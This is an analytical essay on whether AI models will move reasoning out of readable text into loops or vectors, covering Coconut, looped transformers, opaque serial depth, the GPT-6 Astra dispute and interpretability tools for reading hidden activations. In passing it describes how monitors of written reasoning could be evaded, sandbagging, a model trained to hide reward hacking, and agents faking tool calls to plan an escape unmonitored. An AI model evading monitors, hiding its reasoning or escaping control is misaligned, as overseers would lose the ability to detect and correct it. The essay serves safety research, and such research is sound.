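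If the monitor's score falls by 10 points or more, but only on tasks the newer model can do silently, that would be a good reason to move people to interpretability, because asking for longer traces wouldn't reliably bring the reasoning back into the text. If the model leaves reasoning out from habit, developers can pay for longer reasoning or ask follow-up questions, and most work on traces can continue. If the monitor does worse only when the prompt mentions it, researchers should find out which part of training taught the model to respond that way and rely more on monitors that see actions, though they would still need another way to detect sandbagging.

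## Will developers build models that need less written reasoning?

The tests described so far measure finished models. But developers usually decide before training starts how much computation a model can do between written tokens. A new architecture could therefore remove much of the need for written reasoning in a single release, however informative earlier models' traces were.

### Coconut: feeding a vector back in

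An ordinary model turns its final vector into a token, then feeds that token's vector into the next forward pass. Coconut, which Hao and colleagues at Meta introduced in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024), skips the token and feeds in the final vector itself. After a set number of these hidden steps, the model switches back to text and writes its answer.

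Suppose the toy model from the squaring example has a fourth layer, so it can do four steps per pass. An ordinary version prints 40, then 32, then 99, while a Coconut version feeds the vectors for 40 and 32 back in as input and prints only 99.

Vectors can also hold far more information than tokens. A token from a vocabulary of 131,072 carries at most 17 bits, while a vector of 8,192 numbers at 16 bits each could hold 131,072 bits. Nobody knows how much of that capacity a model could use.

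Hao and colleagues tested Coconut on GPT-2, a model from 2019 with 124 million parameters.

| How the model reasoned | School mathematics | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| In writing | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| In vectors (Coconut) | 34.1% | 97.0% |
| With pause tokens in place of the vectors | 24.1% | 96.6% |
| Not at all | 16.5% | 76.7% |

On the logic puzzles, the version with pause tokens did almost as well as the one that fed vectors back. It went through the same training schedule but had no vectors to feed back, so the schedule seems to explain nearly all of the gain. In mathematics, feeding vectors back added about 10 percentage points, but written reasoning was still better. These are small, old results, and they are weak evidence about whether a leading model would reason better in vectors than in words.

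### Recurrent depth: running the same layers again

A looped transformer keeps the written tokens but does more work before each one. The blog Astral Codex Ten gives an example with four layers. The vectors go through layers 1, 2 and 3, but then return to layer 2 instead of moving on to layer 4. They go through layers 2 and 3 three times in all:

1 → 2 → 3 → 2 → 3 → 2 → 3 → 4

That makes eight steps from four layers. In the squaring example, the first pass now reaches 32 and prints it, and the second prints 99, so the reader sees one intermediate result instead of two.

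The loop ends when the model outputs a token. The next pass starts again at the first layer and can attend to earlier positions only as an ordinary transformer does. The number of layers and the number of loops therefore limit the depth of hidden reasoning in a looped model. In Coconut, by contrast, each additional vector extends the same hidden chain, so depth grows in proportion to the number of hidden steps.

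### Measuring the depth

Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced opaque serial depth in March 2026 to compare both designs on one scale. They treat a model as a circuit of simple operations, each taking at most two numbers. The depth is the number of operations on the longest path through the circuit that doesn't pass through anything readable. Operations that can happen at the same time count as one step. Adding four numbers, for example, takes two steps, because the circuit can add two pairs at once and then add the results.

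Their simplest example is a network with one input, two layers of four units, and one output:

- In the first layer, each unit multiplies the input by a weight and replaces a negative result with zero, which takes 2 steps.
- In the second, each unit multiplies four numbers by weights (1 step), adds them up (2 steps) and replaces a negative result with zero (1 step), which makes 4.
- The output multiplies four numbers by weights and adds them up, which takes 3 steps.

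The depth is therefore at most 9. It could be lower, because a different circuit might compute the same thing in fewer steps.

For a standard transformer, Redwood Research gives an approximate formula:

depth = layers × (4 log₂ width + log₂ context + 17)

Width is the number of entries in each vector, context is the number of tokens the model can read, and both logarithms are rounded up. For a model with 100 layers, a width of 8,192 and a context of 131,072 tokens, the logarithms are 13 and 17, so each layer adds 52 + 17 + 17 = 86 steps.

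| Design | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model, with or without a trace | 8,600 |
| All layers run twice | 17,200 |
| All layers run ten times | 86,000 |
| Coconut with 1,000 hidden steps | 8,600,000 |

The ordinary model gets the same figure however long its trace is, because every token it writes counts as readable and the count starts again. Redwood Research sets three conditions for a token to count:

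- The model learned to produce human-made material at that point in the computation. Code, images and audio qualify as well as prose, and so do other models' traces.
- Practically every token the model can use got its meaning from that early training or from people. This rules out Coconut's vectors, blends of several tokens, and new tokens with no human meaning.
- Nobody has changed the model so that it treats the tokens as another kind of data, such as a coded copy of its activations.

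Redwood Research adds that training must not pass corrections back through a token as if it were an adjustable set of numbers, since the token could then take on a meaning different from the one people read in it.

These conditions allow some unreadable tokens. If reinforcement learning gradually turns a trace into gibberish, the gibberish still counts as natural language. Redwood Research accepts this because it wants a figure that a company can calculate before training. A low depth limits how much serial reasoning can happen inside the activations, but doesn't show that the written reasoning makes sense.

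The figure also depends on what counts as a simple operation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate a depth of 11,662 for Gemma 3 27B, one of Google's open models. Redwood's formula gives about 5,300 for the same model. Two companies could therefore publish figures that differ by about a factor of two for models of equal depth.

### Does looping pay at equal compute?

Looping saves memory because the model stores fewer layers, but rerunning a layer takes as much arithmetic as running a new one. Suppose an answer is limited to 100,000 layer runs. A 100-layer model can write 1,000 tokens if it runs each layer once per token, 500 if it runs them all twice, and 100 if it runs them ten times. Looping is worthwhile only if it improves the answer more than using the same compute to write extra tokens would, so comparisons should give both designs equal compute.

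One such comparison favours looping in mathematics. The Decoder's *Math needs thinking time, everyday knowledge needs memory* describes work by Frey and colleagues, a German team that trained 12-layer models with about 200 million parameters. Each layer could repeat its computation up to three times. The looped model scored 6.4% higher on mathematics than an ordinary 36-layer model that used the same compute. Looping hardly helped with everyday knowledge, presumably because repeating a computation doesn't supply facts that aren't stored in the weights.

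According to the technology site ixbt.com (*Z.ai представила ИИ-модель GLM-5.4*, 2026), the Chinese developer Z.ai found instead that looped models trained from scratch did worse than ordinary models at equal compute. The company therefore took a finished model, GLM-5, and trained it further to run 28 of its layers twice. In a trial on a model with 30 billion parameters, this method improved performance noticeably and used about 10% more training compute. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because Frey's team found an advantage only in mathematics, and on a model thousands of times smaller than GLM-5.

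The resulting model, GLM-5.4, has 750 billion parameters. Z.ai claims that it matches models with 2 to 3 trillion, but the company released no benchmark scores for the model itself, as Maier (2026) points out in *GLM-5.4 Runs Its Middle Layers Twice*. Inc. Russia reports that the model used 10% to 14% fewer reasoning tokens on some of Z.ai's tests, because the loops did some of the work that would otherwise be done in the trace. This saving is too small to offset the extra compute of the second pass. If all layers use the same compute, it would offset running 28 of them twice only in a model with at least 170 layers, far more than open models usually have. So if looping helps GLM-5.4, it must do so mainly by improving its answers.

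Looping a finished model without further training doesn't seem to work at this scale. Chen and colleagues (2026) reported a gain of 2.6 percentage points on a broad knowledge test for a model with 4 billion parameters, and at most 1.1 for one with 30 billion. Digisensus, a small firm, tried the same method on two newer models, with 27 billion and 125 billion parameters. Its *Looping transformers on the most popular open-source models* reports that none of the dozens of settings improved accuracy beyond noise, and that some lowered it. Frey's results suggest that loops should help least on knowledge tests, so this doesn't rule out a gain in mathematics. But it does suggest that a developer can't get hidden reasoning just by repeating the layers of a model that wasn't trained to loop.

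Researchers have also moved towards fewer loops. Huginn, a looped model that Geiping and colleagues published in early 2025, averaged 32 loops in training and could use 64 afterwards. Ouro, published later that year, used four. Loopie, which had 20 billion parameters and was the largest looped research model when it came out in July 2026, used two. Current evidence therefore supports two or three passes through some of the layers, and gives little reason to expect hundreds.

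### Why written reasoning is hard to replace

Developers still use tokens, even though vectors can hold much more, partly because training a model to reason in vectors is slow. When an ordinary model trains on a text of 1,000 tokens, it can predict all 1,000 at once, because the input at every position is already there. In Coconut, the input at position 500 is a vector that the model has to compute at position 499. A thousand hidden steps therefore take a thousand passes, one after another, which makes poor use of chips designed to do many things at the same time.

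Another reason is that models have no examples of reasoning in vectors to imitate. Astral Codex Ten notes that models learn to reason in text partly by reading the working of people who wrote down their false starts and second thoughts. Reinforcement learning can't easily make up for the missing examples, because it strengthens attempts that succeed, and a model that has never reasoned in vectors will rarely succeed by accident.

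Hao and colleagues got around the problem by first training the model on written solutions. They then replaced the first written step with vectors, then the second, and so on. Without this gradual schedule, Coconut scored 14.4% in mathematics, slightly less than the same model with no reasoning.

Looped transformers avoid both difficulties. Two loops double the number of consecutive layers, but the model can still process every position of a text at once. It also still learns by predicting human text, because every loop ends in a token. This is probably why developers have adopted looping first. Z.ai's conversion of a finished model makes adoption even easier.

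The obstacles to reasoning in vectors may not last. Models now generate enormous numbers of correct traces, which developers could use in a gradual training schedule like Hao's. Redwood Research is particularly concerned about the full-bandwidth transformer, an August 2026 design by Wang and colleagues that can carry hidden vectors from one token to the next through a whole context.

Google has already released a model with a high opaque serial depth by Redwood's definition. DiffusionGemma drafts a passage, then revises it over several rounds, carrying vectors as well as words from each round to the next. Google DeepMind's researchers argue that they can often tell what those vectors encode ("Could interpretability read reasoning that never becomes text?"). Text diffusion does not require carrying vectors between rounds, and a similar design that carried only words would have a low depth.

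### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September 2026, *The Information*, a technology publication, cited an anonymous source with knowledge of Astra's development in reporting that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in the model. Hashim quotes Ryan Greenblatt as writing that, if true, this "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, reacted with an expletive. Kahn reports that Steven Adler, another former OpenAI researcher, told his followers that OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines.

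Jakub Pachocki replied within hours that the depth of OpenAI's current models, including Astra, "is within a factor of two of GPT-4". He did not deny that Astra loops some of its layers.

If the figure is right, Astra is not a neuralese model like Coconut. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's layer count, but Astral Codex Ten assumes 120 for the sake of argument. Astra would then take at most 240 layer steps before each token. A plan that needed thousands of steps in a row would still have to pass through the written reasoning trace.

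The comparison doesn't show how much deeper Astra is than the model it replaced. GPT-4 came out in 2023, and later reasoning models may well be shallower, since they can make up for less depth by writing more. If GPT-5.6 Sol takes 80 layer steps per token (an invented number), Astra could take three times as many and still be within a factor of two of GPT-4. Pachocki's figure also describes only how Astra runs now, not how many loops it was trained with, which would affect how far OpenAI could raise the number later.

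Doubling a model's depth may also matter more than it seems. Redwood Research finds that the depth of open models has hardly grown in recent years, so a doubling would equal years of ordinary scaling. In the study that put GPT-5.5's no-CoT time horizon at 3 minutes, experiments on open-weight models suggested that adding 30% more layers doubles the horizon. One of the researchers has since warned that these experiments had several confounders. At that rate, doubling the depth would multiply the horizon by about 6 and raise GPT-5.5's from 3 minutes to about 19, which is within the 15 to 40 minutes estimated for Astra.

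This match is weak evidence that looping caused the jump. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether Astra is twice as deep as GPT-5.5, and a repeated layer probably adds less than a new one. OpenAI researchers have attributed Astra's lower monitorability to greater intelligence instead. Redwood Research thinks the public evidence is consistent with depth being a significant cause. OpenAI could settle much of this by training a smaller version of Astra with and without the loops and publishing both no-CoT scores.

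Pachocki promised more details about the architecture, but he did not discuss recurrent depth when he explained in *An Alien Mind* (2026) why OpenAI can rely less and less on reasoning traces. He instead gave three other causes. Models now mix their reasoning with messages and tool use that OpenAI has to supervise, they are better at manipulating their own reasoning, and better pretraining lets them do more without written reasoning.

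Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, including Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, the first two names on the 2025 position paper. Understanding AI, a newsletter, reports that the three had been pushing for industry-wide commitments to keep reasoning monitorable, and that Korbak believes he was fired for this. OpenAI says that they mishandled sensitive information and that the decision was unrelated to raising safety concerns. In a joint letter, the three called on companies not to go ahead with developments that further reduce monitorability while safety depends on it.

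### Is a loop just another layer?

The best defence of Astra's design is that nobody objected when developers made models deeper by adding layers. A 50-layer model that runs every layer twice does as many steps before each token as a 100-layer model, and both must then output a token. The looped model may even be worse at hidden reasoning, because it uses the same layers for both halves of the work. On this view, people should worry about the number of steps, however a developer adds them.

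That seems right for any single model with a fixed number of loops. But a developer can add loops more easily than layers. To double a model's real layers, a company has to pay to train a larger model from the start, whereas it may only have to change a setting to double the loops. Geiping and colleagues rarely let Huginn use 64 loops in training, yet it could use that many afterwards. A company could likewise train a model mostly at two loops, publish a reassuringly low depth, and raise the number of loops when a competitor pulls ahead.

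The usable range of loop counts may be narrow. In experiments by Fu and colleagues (2026) on models with 318 million parameters, ordinary looped transformers got worse between three and six loops and collapsed at nine. A modified version could train with up to twelve, but its performance became unpredictable beyond the number it had trained with. So whether a company can increase the number of loops in a deployed model depends on how it trained the model, which outsiders can't tell from the depth alone.

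People also disagree about how many operations in a row a model can do without text before it is too many. Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, once proposed counting a model as mainly reliant on text if it did fewer than about 100,000. By his count, one pass of GPT-3 takes about 400, so it could loop 250 times before reaching that limit. Geoffrey Irving of AISI thought the limit was far too high. The July attack on Hugging Face supports Irving's view, because the agents there found that they could fake tool calls, the commands a model sends to other software. A model that can do this might need only enough hidden reasoning to think of the trick, and could then work out the rest of an escape where it isn't monitored.

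### How far a shift might go

Greenblatt and others feared that Astra would set a precedent. Within three months, two more developers announced looped models. As Willison (2026) notes in *GLM-5.4*, Thinking Machines Lab, an American company, released Inkling 2 Mini on 20 November and said that it runs its middle layers three times for every token. Z.ai followed three days later. These releases show that looping has become an ordinary commercial choice, which companies advertise. Thinking Machines presents writing fewer tokens as a benefit. Both developers may have started work before the news about Astra, so the releases don't show that OpenAI's example persuaded anyone.

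According to Inc. Russia, Z.ai plans to give its next model more parameters and more depth, and is studying ways to give hard problems more loops than easy ones. Allocating loops this way would be worse for trace monitoring than spreading the same average number evenly, because the hidden reasoning would be deepest on the problems where a monitor most needs a trace.

Developers also have reasons to keep written reasoning. Each extra loop uses compute that could instead generate more written tokens. Unlike with loops, a model can write for hours on a hard problem and refer back to any line. Developers also use traces to find out why a model failed or cheated. OpenAI has called trace monitoring its main bet for checking alignment, so it would have to replace a large part of its safety work before it could give up readable reasoning.

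In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and others published in 2025, a leading company adopts full neuralese in March 2027. That now looks early. Looping is a much smaller step than full neuralese, and none of the evidence here shows a company close to replacing the trace with vectors in a flagship model. But bounded looping will probably be common by the end of 2027, because it works on existing models and needs little extra training. If so, most leading models will still write out their reasoning for long problems but will write less for short ones.

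### Small scaling runs at equal compute

Researchers could test how much developers stand to gain from deeper looping by training four small designs that each take 24 layer steps per token:

- 24 ordinary layers
- 12 layers that each run twice
- 6 layers that each run four times
- 16 ordinary layers, with the middle eight running twice during the last tenth of training, as in Z.ai's conversion

The ordinary model would come in four sizes (100 million, 300 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters) and would train on 20 tokens per parameter. The other designs would get the same total compute. Training each design three times at each of the three smaller sizes and once at the largest would cost about $16,000, assuming a processor that does 400 trillion operations a second costs $4 an hour.

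The researchers should measure how well each model predicts new text, which is what developers mostly care about at this stage. They should then fine-tune all the models on chains of calculations like the squaring example, and find the longest chain each can complete with and without writing out the steps. A looped design succeeds if, at the largest size, it predicts text as well as the ordinary model with at least 10% less compute.

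If four passes succeed and the saving grows from one size to the next, developers have a strong reason to keep adding loops. Interpretability research should then get more people before those models arrive. If the saving shrinks with size, or two passes always beat four, looping will probably stay shallow, and most work on traces can continue. If loops lengthen the silent chains but don't get better at predicting text, developers would lose little by avoiding them, and an agreement to do so would be worth pursuing.

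All of these models would be much smaller than Astra, and the gain that Chen and colleagues found at 4 billion parameters had vanished by 27 billion in Digisensus' test. A trend that is still rising at 3 billion parameters is therefore weaker evidence about larger models than one that has already started to fall.

The cheapest useful test of Coconut is to repeat the original comparison, including the version with pause tokens, on open models with 1, 4 and 8 billion parameters. If reasoning in vectors beats both pause tokens and written reasoning in mathematics, and by a wider margin in the larger models, the main technical argument against neuralese would be seriously weakened. That result would justify a larger shift of research effort to interpretability than any result about looping would.

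### A published depth for every release

The other test needs no training. With each new model, a developer would publish its opaque serial depth, the definition it used, and the same figure for the previous model. For looped models, it would also publish the largest number of loops used during training. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have released a program that calculates an upper bound on the depth, so the test would take an engineer perhaps a day.

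Companies may not want to reveal their architecture, but a single number would reveal little about it, and Pachocki has already published a ratio. Companies could also give the figure to a regulator in confidence. Those that signed the EU's code of practice, including OpenAI, must already send the EU's AI Office a report on each model by the time it goes on the market, as TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) explains.

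No open reasoning model is deeper than 17,000 by Redwood Research's definition, and Redwood would be surprised if any closed model were deeper than 34,000. A depth below 34,000 would therefore be no reason to change how effort is divided. It wouldn't mean that the traces are informative, since Astra is probably below 34,000 and OpenAI still found it harder to monitor than Sol.

If a model's depth is between 34,000 and 170,000, the developer should repeat the no-CoT tests before release, and some people should move to interpretability if the no-CoT horizon has also jumped. Above 170,000, ten times the depth of the deepest open model, researchers should no longer assume that dangerous plans must appear in the written reasoning. If every 30% increase in depth doubled the no-CoT horizon, a tenfold increase in depth would raise the horizon from 3 minutes to about 22 hours. The rule probably fails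 long before that, but even a tenth of the increase in horizon would cover most of the tasks for which monitors now depend on written reasoning.

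## Could interpretability read reasoning that never becomes text?

If models move their reasoning into loops or vectors, shifting people from trace monitoring to interpretability helps only if more interpretability work would make that reasoning readable. In the earlier worked example, the interpretability-heavy plan was worth 6 if reasoning became hidden. If poor tools lowered that to 3, the group would have to put the chance of hidden reasoning above 0.83 before switching, instead of 0.56, and the positive test result that raised its estimate to 0.73 would no longer justify the switch. Testing the interpretability tools can therefore matter as much to the decision as testing the models.

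### Checking a tool against known steps

Researchers can test an interpretability tool on a model that reasons in vectors if they already know the correct intermediate steps. They try to recover those steps from the vectors, then alter a vector and check whether the answer changes as predicted.

The simplest way to recover a step is vocabulary projection, which lists the tokens that a vector most resembles, as the logit lens did for filler tokens. Researchers can also train a probe, a small classifier that learns from labelled activations to detect one thing, such as the number 32. Both methods can find a value that the model never uses, so researchers also need activation patching, which copies vectors between runs, as in the filler experiments, to test whether the value affects the output.

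In the squaring example, the Coconut version of the toy model goes through vectors for 40 and 32 and then prints 99. Suppose a tool finds 32 in the second vector. Researchers could replace that vector with one from a run that had reached 50 at the same point. Since 50² + 9 ends in 09, and 9² + 10 ends in 91, the answer should change from 99 to 91. If the answer stays at 99, the model isn't relying on that vector. If it changes to any other number, the replacement may just have disrupted the calculation.

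### Do the models need their vectors?

In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) studied Coconut and a related method called CODI. CODI trains one model to solve problems both in text and in vectors, and trains it to reach the same internal state before the answer in both cases. They applied each method to GPT-2 and to Llama 3.2 1B, which is about ten times larger, and used six hidden steps per question.

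Dilgren and Wiegreffe first cut the hidden reasoning short and forced the models to answer. On two sets of logic puzzles, the answers hardly ever changed, even with no hidden steps. They also trained models that could answer either directly or after hidden steps. On the puzzles, Coconut did equally well both ways, and CODI's scores differed by at most 0.4 percentage points. Coconut's high scores on logic puzzles therefore seem to come from its training, as the earlier comparison with pause tokens suggested. There is little point in decoding vectors that a model doesn't need, so they used only mathematics for the rest of the study.

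The hidden steps do help in mathematics. A separate team trained a CODI version of Llama 3.2 1B that solved 36.7% of a set of school problems when answering directly, 41.6% when reasoning in vectors and 42.1% when reasoning in writing.

### How much of the solution is readable?

In one problem, someone spends 10 minutes on each of three crosswords and 5 minutes on each of eight sudokus, and the task is to find the total time. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe projected Coconut's vectors onto the vocabulary, the top tokens included 30, then 40, then 70, which are the two subtotals and the answer.

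To do this at scale, they took the ten closest tokens to each vector and searched for all the numbers in a correct solution, with the inputs to each step appearing before its result. These are the shares of correctly answered problems for which the search succeeded:

| Where the search could find a step's inputs | Coconut on GPT-2 | The other three models |
|---|---|---|
| In the vectors only | 65% | 8% to 17% |
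| In the vectors or the question | 93% | 65% to 71% |

The other three models mostly stored the results of steps and not the numbers that went into them, so the search also had to use the question. To check that the search wasn't too lenient, Dilgren and Wiegreffe also searched for the solutions to five unrelated problems. The search found at least one of them only 2% to 8% of the time.

When the models got the answer wrong, the search found a correct solution in only 24% to 36% of cases. This isn't surprising, since a model that gets a problem wrong probably didn't follow a correct solution. But it means looking for a known solution can't reveal an unexpected one.

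Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore tried a second method, which doesn't require knowing the solution. It takes the top number in each vector and lists the calculations that could have produced it. It then changes a number in the question and checks whether the number in the vector changes accordingly. For Coconut on GPT-2, this recovered a complete solution for 93% of right answers when each step had to pass one of three such checks, and 67% when each had to pass all three. The rate for wrong answers was up to 62 percentage points lower, perhaps because the model skips steps in those cases. This limits the method's use for monitoring, which matters most when the model doesn't do what it should.

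The separate CODI team used activation patching to test whether the model relies on the values the tools find. Their problems had two intermediate results, which the model stored in the third and fifth vectors. When they replaced either vector with an average from other problems that had the same intermediate result, accuracy didn't fall, but it did when the average came from problems with a different result. Replacing the fifth vector this way also produced the answer implied by the new value far more often than using a random vector did. This still didn't happen very often, because the model could read the original numbers in the question.

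The team then blurred the numbers in the model's representation of the question, which reduced accuracy from about 55% to almost nothing. Restoring the original vectors raised accuracy to about 20%, as did inserting vectors from other problems with the same intermediate results. The vectors therefore hold a useful part of the calculation, in a form that carries over between problems. This was a short project with 20 problem templates, so it provides little evidence about less orderly reasoning.

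### When one vector holds several possibilities

A model reasoning in text chooses one token at a time, but a vector might hold several candidate next steps at once, which researchers call superposition. A reader would then have to follow several branches instead of one chain. The original Coconut study interpreted its logic puzzle results as a sign that the model was searching many branches in parallel, but that is hard to reconcile with the finding that the model doesn't need its hidden steps.

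Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, looked for superposition in three settings. They first gave QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model, blends of tokens in place of single tokens. The model processed each blend almost the same way as the most likely token alone, partly because that token dominated most of the blends. They then trained GPT-2 with Coconut on logic puzzles, where it scored 99.0% with hidden steps and 96.6% without. The final answer was the strongest candidate from the first hidden step onwards, so the model had apparently worked it out while reading the question.

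Only small models trained from scratch on the puzzles showed signs of superposition. A two-layer model scored 94.5% with hidden steps and 13.8% without, and its vectors gave some weight to wrong turns as well as to the correct next step. A 12-layer model scored 61.6% with hidden steps and 63.0% without, so the hidden steps didn't help. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues suggest that models pretrained on text learn to settle on one token in their last layers, and that larger models find shortcuts more easily.

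This is mildly encouraging for interpretability, because leading models start from text. Even in the two-layer model, vocabulary projection showed which branches were under consideration, so superposition needn't make reasoning unreadable. But a large model trained to reason in vectors from the start might reason quite differently.

### Turning activations into sentences

A list of tokens can show a subtotal, but it's a poor way to express a thought such as "this is probably a test, so I should behave". Some researchers therefore train a language model to describe activations in sentences, but that model may write something plausible regardless of what the activations contain.

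iter.ca's *Latent reasoning oracles research notes* describe an attempt to do this with the hidden steps of a CODI model. The descriptions were "mostly coherent but wrong". When asked what the model was thinking about, for example, the describing model simply gave the final answer, probably because all its training tasks had involved that answer. Better training examples are hard to make, because somebody would already have to know what the vectors mean.

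Anthropic's natural language autoencoders don't need such examples. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how to train them from two copies of the model being studied. One copy learns to describe an activation in a few short paragraphs, and the other learns to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the first copy when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. The trained autoencoders captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the Claude models' activations.

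Nothing in this reward requires the description to be true, or even readable. Some early runs produced garbled text while the reconstructions kept improving. The researchers avoided this by first training both copies on short texts by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what goes on inside a language model as it reads a passage. They also made several checks for invented or hidden content:

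- They compared claims about the text that Claude had read with the text itself. Many were false, but claims about general themes were more reliable than names or quotations.
- They deleted individual claims. Deleting true ones did more damage to the reconstruction on average, but the effect was too noisy to settle whether any particular claim was true.
- They looked for claims that recurred at several nearby tokens, and found that these were more likely to be true.
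- They paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled them and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so the two copies probably weren't using a private code.
- They edited a description and used the resulting change in the rebuilt activation to steer Claude. Changing a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse" worked about half the time.

The first three checks apply only to claims about the text Claude had read. Claims about its reasoning might be more or less accurate than these, and researchers usually can't check them against a known answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found indirect ways to check claims about one belief, whether Claude Opus 4.6 thinks it is being tested. Descriptions mentioned testing more often during tests than in real use, and tended to mention it less when the researchers made the test prompts more realistic. Steering Claude's activations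 towards or away from the idea of a test also had the expected effect. This is good evidence that the descriptions track the belief, but they can't be used to measure how strongly Claude holds it.

They also tried the tool on a Claude model that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in its reward system and hide this. AI agents that could question the model and read the descriptions were able to find the cause of its behavior without access to its training data, which earlier tools hadn't reliably allowed. But when the tool read a later layer, the descriptions mentioned particular habits and not the motive behind them, so an auditor who didn't know which layer to read could easily have missed the motive.

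### Unspoken steps in large models

In July 2026, another Anthropic team published a simpler tool, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026). They measured how a small change in an activation affects the model's output, at that point in the text or later, and averaged the effect over a thousand texts. This gives a direction in the activations for each token in the vocabulary, so the lens can pick up words that the model is using but isn't about to write.

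For example, when Claude has to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, "spider" appears in its middle layers. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions of this kind, swaps produced the predicted answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the list in that order.

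Swapping the animals worked only in earlier layers than swapping the answers, by about 17% of the network's depth. If the animal swaps had worked only because the direction for "spider" already contained some of the answer, 8, both kinds of swap should have taken effect at the same depth. The researchers also used a probe to represent each unspoken step without the lens, then split that representation into a part that the lens could read and a part that it couldn't. The readable part made up only about 10% to 15% of the variation, but swapping it changed the answer as predicted 61% of the time. Swapping the rest did so 28% of the time, and only 6% when the researchers stopped it from influencing the readable part.

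Anthropic also reports that when researchers suppressed these readable representations, Claude still spoke fluently and recalled simple facts but lost its more complex abilities. If long plans must pass through these representations, reading them might offer some of the protection that written traces offer now.

However, the lens can miss routine calculations. When Claude continued a passage with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens. Numbers appeared only when a question required a count. The lens might therefore reveal a plan that needs fresh thought but miss a deception that training had made routine. The lens also covers only concepts that fit in a single token, so it could miss parts of a complicated plan.

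### How far do small models stand in for large ones?

None of these studies tested a large model on a long chain of hidden reasoning. Coconut and CODI reason through several hidden steps, but they are tiny models that do school arithmetic. Claude is large, but the experiments on it mostly involve one or two unspoken steps within a single forward pass.

Coconut and CODI also learned from written solutions, so their latent reasoning may be readable because it imitates the steps people write. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that vocabulary projection may fail on models that learn latent reasoning during pretraining. It could also fail after reinforcement learning that rewards only the answer, because that training doesn't reward the model for keeping the human steps.

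The effect of model size is unclear even among the small models. The second method recovered solutions from CODI about as often on Llama as on GPT-2, but its recovery rate for Coconut was up to 49 percentage points lower on Llama. Coconut beat a model with no reasoning by 16 points on GPT-2 but by less than 6 on Llama, so the Llama version may have relied less on its vectors, which could explain part of the drop.

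Looped models matter more in practice because developers are already releasing them. An earlier version of Dilgren and Wiegreffe's study cites Lu and colleagues (2025), who found that vocabulary projection became less meaningful at greater depth in the looped model Huginn. A model like GLM-5.4, which began as an ordinary model and runs its middle layers only twice, should be easier to read than one designed for dozens of loops. Google DeepMind's claim about the vectors in DiffusionGemma is also more relevant than results on GPT-2, because Google has released DiffusionGemma for actual use.

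Reading activations at scale is also expensive. Training a natural language autoencoder for a model with 27 billion parameters took 16 processors a day and a half, or about $2,300 at the $4 an hour assumed earlier. But each description runs to about 500 tokens, so describing 10,000 hidden steps would take 5 million tokens. A developer could afford that for an investigation, but not for everything a model does, and would have to use cheap probes to choose which activations to describe in full.

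A tool that fails on a billion-parameter model doing sums would probably fail on a frontier model too, but success on the small model is much weaker evidence that the tool would work on a frontier model. The results do establish that feeding vectors back into a model doesn't by itself make its reasoning unreadable.

### A blind test with a fixed budget

In most of these experiments, the researchers knew what they were looking for. A blind test would have one team build the models and another try to read them.

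The builders would invent ten operations with meaningless names, such as "zill" for squaring a number, adding 1 and keeping the last two digits. They would train a model to apply five of them in a row in vectors and print only the result. The readers would see the question, the answer and all the activations, but they wouldn't know what the names mean, so they couldn't work out the steps themselves. They wouldn't be allowed to ask the model their own questions, because that would let them learn the operations one at a time.

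One version of the model would learn from written steps, as Coconut did. The second would start as a copy of the first and get further training that rewards only the final answer, so it could abandon the human steps. The builders would make both versions with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. A model would qualify only if removing the hidden steps lowered its accuracy by at least 20 percentage points.

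Two readers would work separately for 40 hours each, and submit their answers after 10 hours and at the end. For each model, they would get 200 correctly answered questions, plus 50 in which the builders had secretly substituted the activations from another question. Any success on those 50 would come from guesswork. The readers would also choose 50 vectors to swap between questions and say which values each vector contained. The builders, who know the operations, would calculate what each new answer should be and then run the swap.

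Everyone would agree on the pass mark beforehand. A reader should recover every intermediate value in at least 80% of the 200 questions and in no more than 5% of the substituted ones, and at least half the swaps should give the predicted answer. With 200 questions, the margin of error at 80% is about 6 percentage points. The readers should also try questions the model got wrong, scored separately, because existing methods do much worse on those.

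Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained their Coconut version of GPT-2 in about three hours on four processors. If the cost is proportional to the number of parameters, and the further training costs as much as the first stage, training all four models would cost about $7,000 at $4 an hour. The readers would cost another $8,000 at $100 an hour.

If the larger model passes even after training on answers alone, there would be much better reason to expect that interpretability could make up for some of the loss of written reasoning. If it passes after only 10 hours, the main need would be for engineers to turn the method into a monitor. If the score falls short but rises steeply between 10 and 40 hours, the case for adding researchers is strongest, because more work is clearly helping. If only the models trained on written steps pass, interpretability researchers should concentrate on models trained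 without them, and developers who adopt latent reasoning should keep human solutions in its training. If recovery stays below 30% after 40 hours, adding people who use the same tools probably wouldn't help much. New methods would still be worth a modest effort, but most of the people leaving trace monitoring should move to safeguards that don't require reading a model's reasoning.
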